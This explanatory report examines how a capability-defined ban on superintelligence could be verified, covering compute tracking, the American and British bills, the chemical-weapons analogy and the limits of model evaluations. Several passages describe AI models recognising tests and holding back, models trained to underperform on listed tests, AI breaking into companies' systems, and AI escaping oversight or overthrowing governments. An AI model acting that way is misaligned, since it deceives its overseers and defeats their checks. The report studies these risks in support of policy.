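# Verifying a Ban on Superintelligence Defined by Capability

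## What a capability ban is and what verifying one requires

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would far surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the leading AI companies say they aim to build it, and since 2025 campaigners, researchers and some legislators have proposed prohibiting it. Several of the proposals amount to a capability-defined ban, which is violated when a system can do certain things, regardless of who built it or how. Verification means checking that the parties to such a ban comply with it. States have decades of experience verifying limits on missiles, reactors and chemical plants, but an AI system's abilities are harder to inspect than a material like plutonium, which can be weighed, because someone has to get access to the system and test it.

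### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered it the same day. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. By July 2026, 71,390 people had signed.

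The organisers of the proposed ban describe its target in more than one way. In the preamble to the statement, the target is AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most" cognitive tasks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, denied that it proposed a ban in the usual sense and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

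Both conditions concern the end of the prohibition, so neither helps anyone find out whether a company or a state is breaking it in the meantime. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) recounts a version of this complaint from the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued that any workable version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign and might require a global body with essentially unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a statement of principle, but it doesn't help a verifier detect violations.

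### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) says that progress in them depends mainly on computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

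Computing power comes from specialised chips. A common type, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 in mid-2025 and needs the cooling and power supply of a data centre. The largest data centres that year held hundreds of thousands of chips. Each chip draws roughly as much electricity as an average American home, so such a site uses as much as a small city. These figures come from *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Outsiders can see the chip factories and their sales, the transmission lines, the data centre buildings and the heat they give off.

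Data and algorithms leave less evidence. Developers gather enormous numbers of examples from across the internet, then clean and filter them. The algorithms are the model's design and training method, and they exist as code and as the know-how of a fairly small number of researchers. Data and algorithms are both easy to copy, and outsiders mostly learn about them when a developer chooses to publish.

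Training combines the three. A model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. In the first stage, pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, during 2025, according to a summary of that assessment on the law blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

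From a distance, a training run is visible only as a data centre drawing power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, that finding the building does not show what its chips are computing.

Training produces a file of weights, which are hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers. Having the file is close to having the model, but nobody can tell from the numbers what the model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls the machinery inside effectively opaque to human observers.

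Developers then refine the model in post-training, by training it further on specialised material or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less computing but more human labour than pre-training. They may also add "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools, make plans and act on a computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger initial runs. This makes verification harder, because a dangerous ability may appear after pre-training, the most conspicuous stage, has finished. Developers can also pass abilities on cheaply through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, though distillation can't push past the strongest existing model.

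Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training one. If a company sells access to a model, anyone can question it, but if the company keeps it for its own staff, outsiders may not know it exists. Even with public access, a dishonest developer might recognise an inspector from the questions or the internet address and fake the answers, as Baker and colleagues note.

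### Results, ingredients and activities

A treaty can prohibit a result, an ingredient or an activity, and the choice largely decides what inspectors will have to look for.

A capability ban prohibits a result. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before the US Congress, would outlaw an AI system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban on an ingredient restricts something that developers need. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. A ban on an activity restricts what people do. The same draft would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, whether or not the researcher owns a large computer.

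A single agreement can restrict capabilities, training runs and research. In the draft agreement in MIRI's *Summary*, Article I bars signatories from developing capabilities that may lead to superintelligence. Articles II and IV limit large training runs and set the compute thresholds at which monitoring or prohibition begins. Other provisions restrict research.

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernández makes a legal argument against defining a ban by the result it is meant to prevent. Hernández takes the extreme case of a law against any AI that could lead to human extinction. If the law defines its target by that outcome, a court can apply it only after extinction, when there would be no courts. Nuclear rules avoid this problem, Hernández argues, by naming things that an inspector can measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly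 enriched uranium. Hernández would have AI law name dangerous capabilities with similar precision, perhaps including the ability to replicate without human help.

Unlike a rule triggered by a catastrophe, a ban on a capability can take effect before any harm occurs, but only after somebody has built a system with that capability, unless inspectors can predict a system's abilities from the ingredients used to build it. Rules on ingredients and activities can take effect sooner, but they fit the purpose of the ban less closely. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations, but, as Baker and colleagues stress, whether models below that number are safe is a separate question.

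### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Arms control distinguishes monitoring, verification and enforcement, which discussions of a ban often conflate. Monitoring is collecting information through satellites, sensors and inspections, which can be scheduled or made as a challenge when a violation is suspected, as Nonproliferation eLearning's arms control course *Verification and implementation* explains. Verification is judging whether that information fits the rules. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a violation.

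In the nuclear field, separate bodies verify compliance and decide how to respond to breaches. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies, and when it finds an apparent breach it reports to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, which decides on a response. Baker and colleagues apply the same division to AI. They also borrow a practice from nuclear inspection, in which the verifier can presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate. A regime can therefore work without direct evidence of a violation, provided its members agree in advance on how to treat such a refusal.

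Verification usually provides confidence rather than proof. Scher uses "verification" for anything that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is following the rules, and also for some preventive measures. This is broader than normal usage, but it suits a field in which inspectors may have to rely on several weak signals instead of one strong one.

How much confidence a verification method gives depends on who is trying to cheat, and Scher considers three kinds of violator. The most formidable is a covert state project to build superintelligence, with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. Verifiers might not know that it exists. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is better at building AI, but its location and staff are known, it generally obeys the law, and inspectors can negotiate access to it. Rogue academics and other small groups have few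 resources and possibly strong convictions. Scher expects any progress they make to be slow or to come from a new approach to AI.

A measure that works against one of these categories may be useless against another. An auditor stationed at a company won't learn about a defence ministry's undeclared bunker, and a satellite that finds the bunker will miss a dozen researchers using a rack of rented chips. The categories could also overlap, since a government that wanted a secret project would probably recruit staff from the known companies.

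### The case against verifiability, and the case for it

Sceptics of a capability ban argue that there is nothing to inspect before a banned system exists, and that nobody can reliably say which training run will produce one. Scher, who favours a halt, concedes that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting how the inputs to a model affect its abilities. A developer might therefore build a banned system without knowing it.

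Verification may be no easier once the system is running. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for their own developers. Techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough for an outside party to verify these properties, so examiners have to rely on testing. A model that passes a test has shown an ability, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been asked in the wrong way, or may have recognised the test and held back. Scher judges that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what an AI can do, and that test results can only indicate a need to investigate further. Both methods also require access to the model. On this view, a state that signs a capability ban is relying on a promise that its rivals can break in secret, and the only remedy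 would be policing so broad that it raises Ball's worry about unchecked power.

Advocates answer that a verifier doesn't need to see the ability if it can see the industry that produces it. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, compares that industry to the long and largely traceable process behind a nuclear weapon. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines TSMC needs, and most of the leading chip designs come from Nvidia. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in their supplement that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. Data centres are also hard to hide. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available satellite images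 to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the more general point that frontier AI requires compute, which is detectable, countable, concentrated in few hands, and can be withheld by suppliers. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident about one another's large-scale AI work, though much of the technology they envision still has to be built or seriously tested against attempts to defeat it.

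Sceptics are right that chips are not capabilities, but advocates can accept this as long as dangerous capabilities keep requiring a great many chips. It is uncertain how long they will. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing, and Miotti allows that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden facilities would be the first part to fail as the computing requirement shrinks. A sceptic can take this as evidence that any ban would work only for a limited time. Miotti takes it as a reason to conclude a treaty soon, while breakout time (the time a violator would need to get from what the treaty permits to what it forbids) is still long enough for others to notice.

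## Writing a definition that an inspector can apply

The parties to a ban have to agree on what counts as a violation before inspectors can look for one. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that try to put a capability ban into legal language. Both bills are domestic, but they would commit each government to seeking an international ban, so a treaty might well borrow their wording. An inspector can apply a clause if it is clear what evidence would show a violation and who would judge that evidence. The clause should also cover the systems that worry its drafters without covering many others.

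### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, would permanently prohibit ASI and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, have described the prohibited system in several ways. The summary they issued before introducing the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The summary's other test, the ability to disempower humanity, includes overthrowing the US government. A 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". When the sponsors unveiled the bill later that month, Cappelletti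 (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise reported a definition based on exceeding human ability.

An AI that did most office work as well as a competent employee, but no better, would violate a ban on AI that matches humans and comply with a ban on AI that exceeds them. In presenting their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set a much higher threshold of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

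An inspector applying the "match or exceed" test would need to know which humans to use for comparison and how many tasks make up a broad range. A frontier model of late 2026 probably violates the clause if it is compared with an average adult answering written questions in law, medicine and programming, but probably complies if it is compared with leading specialists on projects that last for months. Test scores would be the main evidence, and the new department, advised by a board of experts, would presumably judge them. Until someone specifies the comparison, two competent inspectors could reach opposite verdicts from the same scores.

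Without the phrase about easy modification, a developer could stop just below the capability threshold and leave the last step, such as adding tools or a little more training, until after an inspection. But "easily" could mean a week's work for one engineer or a year's work for a large team. A drafter could settle this by specifying a number of specialists and an amount of computing power, and counting a system as ASI if those resources could bring it over the threshold. Inspectors would then have to use those resources themselves or estimate what they could achieve.

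The disempowerment test is harder to apply. No inspector can stage an attempt to overthrow a government, so the evidence would have to come from tests of lesser abilities such as hacking, deception and long-term planning. Current frontier models have some of these abilities, but nobody has shown that a model could combine them to bring down a state. Depending on how much proof inspectors require, they might find a violation in every frontier model or never find one.

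The bill would also ban systems with certain lesser abilities. Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six, and it would count use solely within a company as deployment.

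Schlangen's main complaint is that this outlaws AI already in use. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account existing models have at least two of the banned traits. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, even after the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's use in research. But the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The article also points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly designing better AI) only once and never defines it, although Casar has cited the bill as a model for banning it.

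The complaint is convincing on hacking, since the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders itself reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI broke into other companies' systems. It is weaker on research, because a press release doesn't bind a court. A judge could read "automate the process" as doing all of the work from first idea to finished model, which would leave a coding assistant legal. If automating any substantial part were enough, almost every leading model would be illegal.

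The sponsors may not mind covering existing systems. According to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks, which suggests that they expect to find some. A low threshold also makes violations easy to prove, because one successful break-in is enough. But if every major developer is in breach on the day the law takes effect, a breach doesn't help inspectors tell who is close to superintelligence. The ban on possession makes this worse, since anyone who had downloaded a sufficiently capable model would also be in violation.

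### The British bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under a procedure that lets a backbencher argue briefly for a new law. Bills of this kind rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government does not support the bill, and gives 13 November as the date for its second reading. ControlAI wrote the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

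The clause numbers and quotations below are from the May 2026 draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. ControlAI published the bill on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and some details may have changed by then. The central definition barely changed; the version Pinsent Masons quotes has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities".

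Clause 3 defines an ASI system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Because this definition doesn't refer to human intelligence, it avoids the argument about which humans to compare the machine with, and on which tasks. It also fits what the drafters fear, since a system that is brilliant at mathematics but has no means of defying the state would remain legal.

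Whether a system can defeat the authorities depends on how capable the authorities are, so the same model could move in and out of legality as a government's computer security changes. An inspector would need to know the state's own weaknesses, which are among its best-kept secrets. The definition could also cover systems that are far from superintelligent. Under the draft, any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify is AI, so a swarm of autonomous military drones able to overwhelm British forces would arguably qualify. A present frontier model might also qualify if it could break into government networks and do serious damage while evading the police, because a system needs to satisfy only one of the definition's verbs, and "circumvent" is much easier to satisfy than "neutralise".

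Sobel has also supported a different definition, proposed as an amendment to another bill, on cyber security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it would define superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to meet all three conditions, so this definition is narrower than clause 3, but it would be no easier to apply because there is no test for the ability to upend international stability. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the British minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around superintelligence, though ministers had to take the possibility seriously.

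In practice, Sobel's bill relies mostly on its rules on precursors, which come in three groups. One group, precursor resources, covers measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary would have to include computing power among them. Suppliers covered by the regime would record who received it, how much and, as far as they knew, for what purpose. An inspector could check these records, although the draft leaves the figures to later regulations.

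Precursor skills are abilities that indicate a system is getting close to ASI. The draft names cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", meaning that people do no more than play a nominal part or supply resources and access at the system's direction.

Several of these definitions are easy to meet. The cyber skill is the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems, with no minimum difficulty, and the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged suggest that frontier models already have it. The financial skill requires enough money to acquire infrastructure, services, staff or other resources, so an agent that could earn the price of renting a server for an afternoon would arguably qualify. Manipulation is harder to measure. The clause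 covers the ability to talk people into almost any seriously harmful act, and no ethical experiment could test that directly, so inspectors would have to rely on harmless substitutes or on court cases after somebody had been hurt.

Under ControlAI's draft, a developer would commit an offence by deliberately working to produce a "material improvement" in a listed precursor skill, or by recklessly risking the development of ASI. The law would presume a substantial risk wherever such an improvement had occurred. Unlike the American bill, the draft does not make it a crime for a system merely to have a precursor skill. Schlangen's objection therefore has less force, because existing models could stay in use while developers faced limits on making them stronger.

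Measuring improvement requires a starting point, and the draft doesn't provide one. An inspector could compare a new model with the developer's previous one, with the best model in the world, or with the same model before its latest training. If a newcomer's first model only equalled its rivals, it would be a huge improvement on the same model before training but no improvement on those rivals. General training also tends to raise many abilities together, so a developer trying to improve a model's programming might also improve its hacking. The draft would therefore require developers to filter training data and manage abilities that spill over into the listed skills. If developers can't improve general abilities without also improving the listed skills, the clause comes close to banning better general-purpose models.

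Under clause 13, an improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. Regulations could set tests and thresholds, but the results would count as evidence without being conclusive, so a court hearing a prosecution would probably have to choose between rival experts. The draft defines "material" only for clause 13, which concerns precautions, and the main offence in clause 7 uses the same word without a definition. Defence lawyers would certainly notice this gap, since an individual could face life imprisonment under clause 7.

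The Home Secretary could act on weaker evidence. Clause 29 allows a renewable emergency order of up to six months if the minister reasonably believes that a skill has reached or is approaching a level that endangers national security, even if nobody has broken the law. This standard suits the uncertain evidence that model testing produces, but it gives a politician wide discretion. Foreign governments would be reluctant to accept a treaty that gave a rival the same power over their companies.

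The remaining group, precursor accelerants, is made up of research goals that would make ASI much easier to build. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list automated AI research, which it defines as AI carrying out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the work without a human approving them before each important stage. Inspectors could look for evidence of this in approval records and project logs, which is easier than measuring intelligence. But an employee who approved every machine-written plan without reading it might keep the project legal. The clause on precursor skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, and adding the same words to the accelerant clause would make it much stronger.

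### Banning an outcome or listing abilities

Katalina Hernández's objection to defining a ban by the catastrophe it should prevent applies only partly to these bills, since a system could violate either one before doing any harm. The objection still applies to proof, because the most convincing evidence that a system can overthrow a government is that it has done so. The American phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is closer to the wording Hernández criticises, since it requires a court to predict how a technology will develop. The list of six traits reduces this problem because developers can see from it which predictions matter.

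Hernández argues for precision from experience of corporate law. Multinational companies arrange their taxes to stop just short of evasion, and can produce audited accounts to show that they have complied. Hernández expects that an AI company would treat a vague ban the same way and might regard fines as a business cost. Hernández suggests that a law could name acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, as well as self-replication. The British list partly does this, since it includes a financial skill.

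Even a precise definition can be evaded. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 named particular guns and features, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without those features. Developers could respond to a list of AI abilities in the same way, by training models to do badly on the listed tests and well on closely related tasks. Vague wording has one advantage, since a company that can't tell where the line is may stay further away from it, but this depends on a regulator that companies both trust and fear. No such regulator exists between rival states, and each government would interpret an unclear term in its own favour.

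### Making developers prove safety

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued over the same problem in a late 2025 debate, which Shapira hosted and published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball's first objection was that a statute needs a definition of superintelligence, and that any plausible definition would ban things people want. He described a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up many sciences including AI research, and outperformed everyone at legal reasoning and programming. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. Ball feared that legislators would in practice permit the next generation of models and ban the one after it because it sounded frightening.

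The American "match or exceed" clause would very likely prohibit Ball's imagined system. The British definition might allow it if the system could not defy the state, although the clauses on skills and accelerants could still stop anyone from building it. Ball's objection therefore counts more against comparisons with human intelligence than against capability bans in general.

Ball also argued that researchers can't establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it under controlled conditions. A ban would then need an exception for an approved group, which would hold a monopoly that might itself be dangerous. The exception would also make verification harder, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work on dangerous systems from forbidden work that looked identical.

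Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence at all. Drug regulators require a manufacturer to run trials, measure the side effects and persuade independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms, without listing every birth defect a medicine must not cause. He proposed the same for AI. If credible experts thought that a system could do serious harm, its developer would have to show that the system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons, or escape control and overthrow the government. He cited nuclear reactors as a precedent, saying that a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

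Ball replied that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban, and Tegmark largely agreed. Ball then questioned whether anyone could meet the standard. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, and about how the company manages risk, rather than for proof that an aircraft will never crash. Ball saw no obvious equivalent for a system that can be used for almost anything. Ball also predicted that the regulator's remit would spread from catastrophes to matters such as job losses, because established industries would use it to block competition.

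Tegmark's approach does remove one of the inspector's worst problems. Under an ordinary ban, the inspector has to show that a model is dangerous, and a model that fails a capability test may still have the ability being tested. Under Tegmark's rule, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so doubt counts against approval. But perhaps no developer can prove this. If Scher is right that nobody can establish an upper limit on what a model can do, no frontier developer could honestly promise that its model won't escape control. The licensing system would then work as a moratorium, which Tegmark might welcome and Ball would see as confirming the original complaint.

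This approach still needs a definition to determine which developers must apply for approval. Otherwise, even spreadsheet developers would need a safety case. "A system that experts think could cause harm" is a definition by predicted outcome, with the prediction left to experts. Tegmark pointed to an alternative that is easier to measure, a definition of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) that he had worked on with Dan Hendrycks and others. By that definition, GPT-4 was 27 per cent of the way to that level and GPT-5 was 57 per cent. A regulator could require approval above a certain score, but an overall score can hide a single dangerous skill, and developers would have a reason to keep the score low.

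Shifting the burden of proof works best when the developer wants something from the regulator. A drug company applies to the US Food and Drug Administration because it can't sell the drug in America otherwise. A government could demand the same evidence from foreign AI companies that want to sell in its market. But a foreign state that builds a system for its own intelligence service has no reason to apply, and if it hides the project, the regulator won't know to ask for proof.

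A treaty could create a similar obligation for facilities that a state has declared. The state would have to show that its work there was permitted, and the other parties could presume a violation if it refused, as Baker and colleagues suggest. This helps with a known laboratory whose owners are stalling, but a state that has complied may be unable to prove it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to show that it had given up its banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret, with poor records, and could never prove it. In 2003 the United States and its allies cited the gaps in Iraq's account as grounds for war, and afterwards found no stockpiles.

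South Africa had more success in 1993, when it opened the records of its dismantled nuclear weapons programme to international inspectors, who could check them against the quantity of uranium that remained. Inspectors have no such check for AI models, because a state can copy a model's weights, delete the original in front of them, and keep an equally capable model without leaving a shortfall in any inventory.

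### A general prohibition with a list for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, faced a similar problem. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, and chemists can always invent new ones, so the convention prohibits chemicals by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Under it, waterworks can legally use chlorine, but chlorine used to attack a town is a chemical weapon.

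Inspectors can't determine the intentions behind the work at every factory, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, including nerve agents such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. A state must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors may visit those that make more than 200 tonnes. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. The schedules are explicitly not a definition of chemical weapons, and the general prohibition still applies to unlisted chemicals.

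Unlike the chemical schedules, the American bill's list of precursors makes having any one listed trait a violation. If its six traits worked like the schedules, a model that could hack or help with AI research would have to be declared and inspected, but only the more general prohibition would make a system illegal. That would answer much of Schlangen's criticism. Graded lists could also ban a few abilities almost entirely and require only routine reporting for those already common in commercial products. The British draft is closer to this pattern because it has a broad definition of ASI and separate lists, but it attaches serious criminal penalties to the lists as well.

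The convention's reliance on purpose is harder to apply to superintelligence. Thiodiglycol in an ink factory is harmless as long as it stays there, but supporters of a ban believe a superintelligent system would be dangerous whatever its builders intended. Sobel told Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to control such a system. The draft therefore does not accept good intentions as a defence. The convention's test of whether a stock fits its declared purpose may be more useful. Inspectors could ask why a company that says it makes customer service software needs a model able to run an AI laboratory, much as chemical inspectors would ask why an ink manufacturer has more thiodiglycol than it needs.

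A general prohibition also protects a treaty while its lists are out of date. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which was on none of the schedules. The convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only in late 2019, but the general prohibition already covered them. AI abilities could change several times in a period that long. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary could add a new skill with Parliament's approval, which might take weeks. A treaty amendment would need the consent of governments that the change could disadvantage.

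Chemical inspectors can also test a sample in a laboratory to learn whether it contains sarin, and a second laboratory will normally get the same answer. But an AI ability such as hacking comes in degrees, and the level an inspector measures depends on the test, the tools and the skill of the person running it. An AI schedule would therefore have to specify a testing procedure and a threshold score for each ability it lists.

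## Testing a declared model for a prohibited capability

If a treaty prohibits a listed ability and inspectors have full use of a model that a state has declared, their next step would be an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes already run many evaluations, so the inspectors wouldn't have to invent their methods. But those methods are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, which is what a state needs to show to prove its compliance.

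### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators can seldom test a banned ability directly, so they first choose tasks to represent it. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Inspectors would be tempted to use the tasks that a computer can mark, since it is much harder to mark a model's judgement about which question deserves six months of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes existing tests as limited to narrow tasks with verifiable results.

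A poor choice of tasks can make a model look stronger than it is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark scores.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Evaluators try different prompts, supply tools, allow more computing time and sometimes train the model further. Their effort varies enormously. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models try to speed up the training of a small language model, in 153 runs that lasted up to eight days on eight H200 chips. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI had used one H100 for less than a day on a similar test, and Anthropic's version ran on ordinary processors. The longest runs therefore used more than 60 times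 as many chip-hours as OpenAI's. If a treaty named the task but not the computing budget, two inspectors could run very different tests under the same name.

Cost also limits this testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the pace of development and the rising cost of computing.

Then the evaluators score the results. A computer can check whether a program runs, but experts have to judge whether a research paper's conclusions hold. Evaluators also need a rule for refusals, since a model that refuses to attack a computer network might still be able to do it.

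Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a threshold and state how uncertain the score is. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact figure literally.

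If a treaty banned models with time horizons above 40 hours, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 would be well below the limit, but the confidence interval would extend above it. The treaty would therefore have to specify in advance who has the burden of proof. The model would pass if inspectors could report a violation only when the whole interval was above 40 hours, but it would fail if the state had to show that the whole interval was below 40 hours.

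### Why a failed test doesn't prove that an ability is missing

In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, then both at MIRI, argued that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Evaluations can therefore show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart considered this a fundamental limit of current methods that extra effort alone would not remove.

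A model's score, c(e), depends on the elicitation method e, which includes the prompts, tools, computing time and any extra training. The model's capability C is the highest c(e) over all possible methods. Inspectors can try only some of these methods, so the best score they find is at most C. If the ban sets a threshold T, a single method for which c(e) reaches T proves a violation. Compliance means that C is below T, so the model must score below T under every possible method, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

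Repeating the test reduces only part of the uncertainty. If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, inspectors can be about 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 1 per cent, but only with that method and on that kind of task. A rate below 1 per cent may still be too high, because for some tasks, such as finding a flaw in a widely used program, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 300 attempts about three times in four, yet a developer who ran it 10,000 times would almost certainly get at least one success.

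Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could assess some risks of misuse with enough effort. This is reasonable when a company sells limited access to a model, because a well-funded evaluator can try harder than most customers. Such an assessment is less helpful against a state that has the weights, its own experts, and years to work on the model after the inspectors have left.

Evaluators' experience in 2026 supports the 2024 argument. METR estimates the limit of a model's ability by testing it on some tasks it can do and some it can't, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had trouble locating that limit. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

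Harder tasks would help for a while, but they are expensive to make. Somebody has to pay an expert for a month to confirm that a task takes that long, and Cotra notes that the human times for METR's longest tasks are more often guesses.

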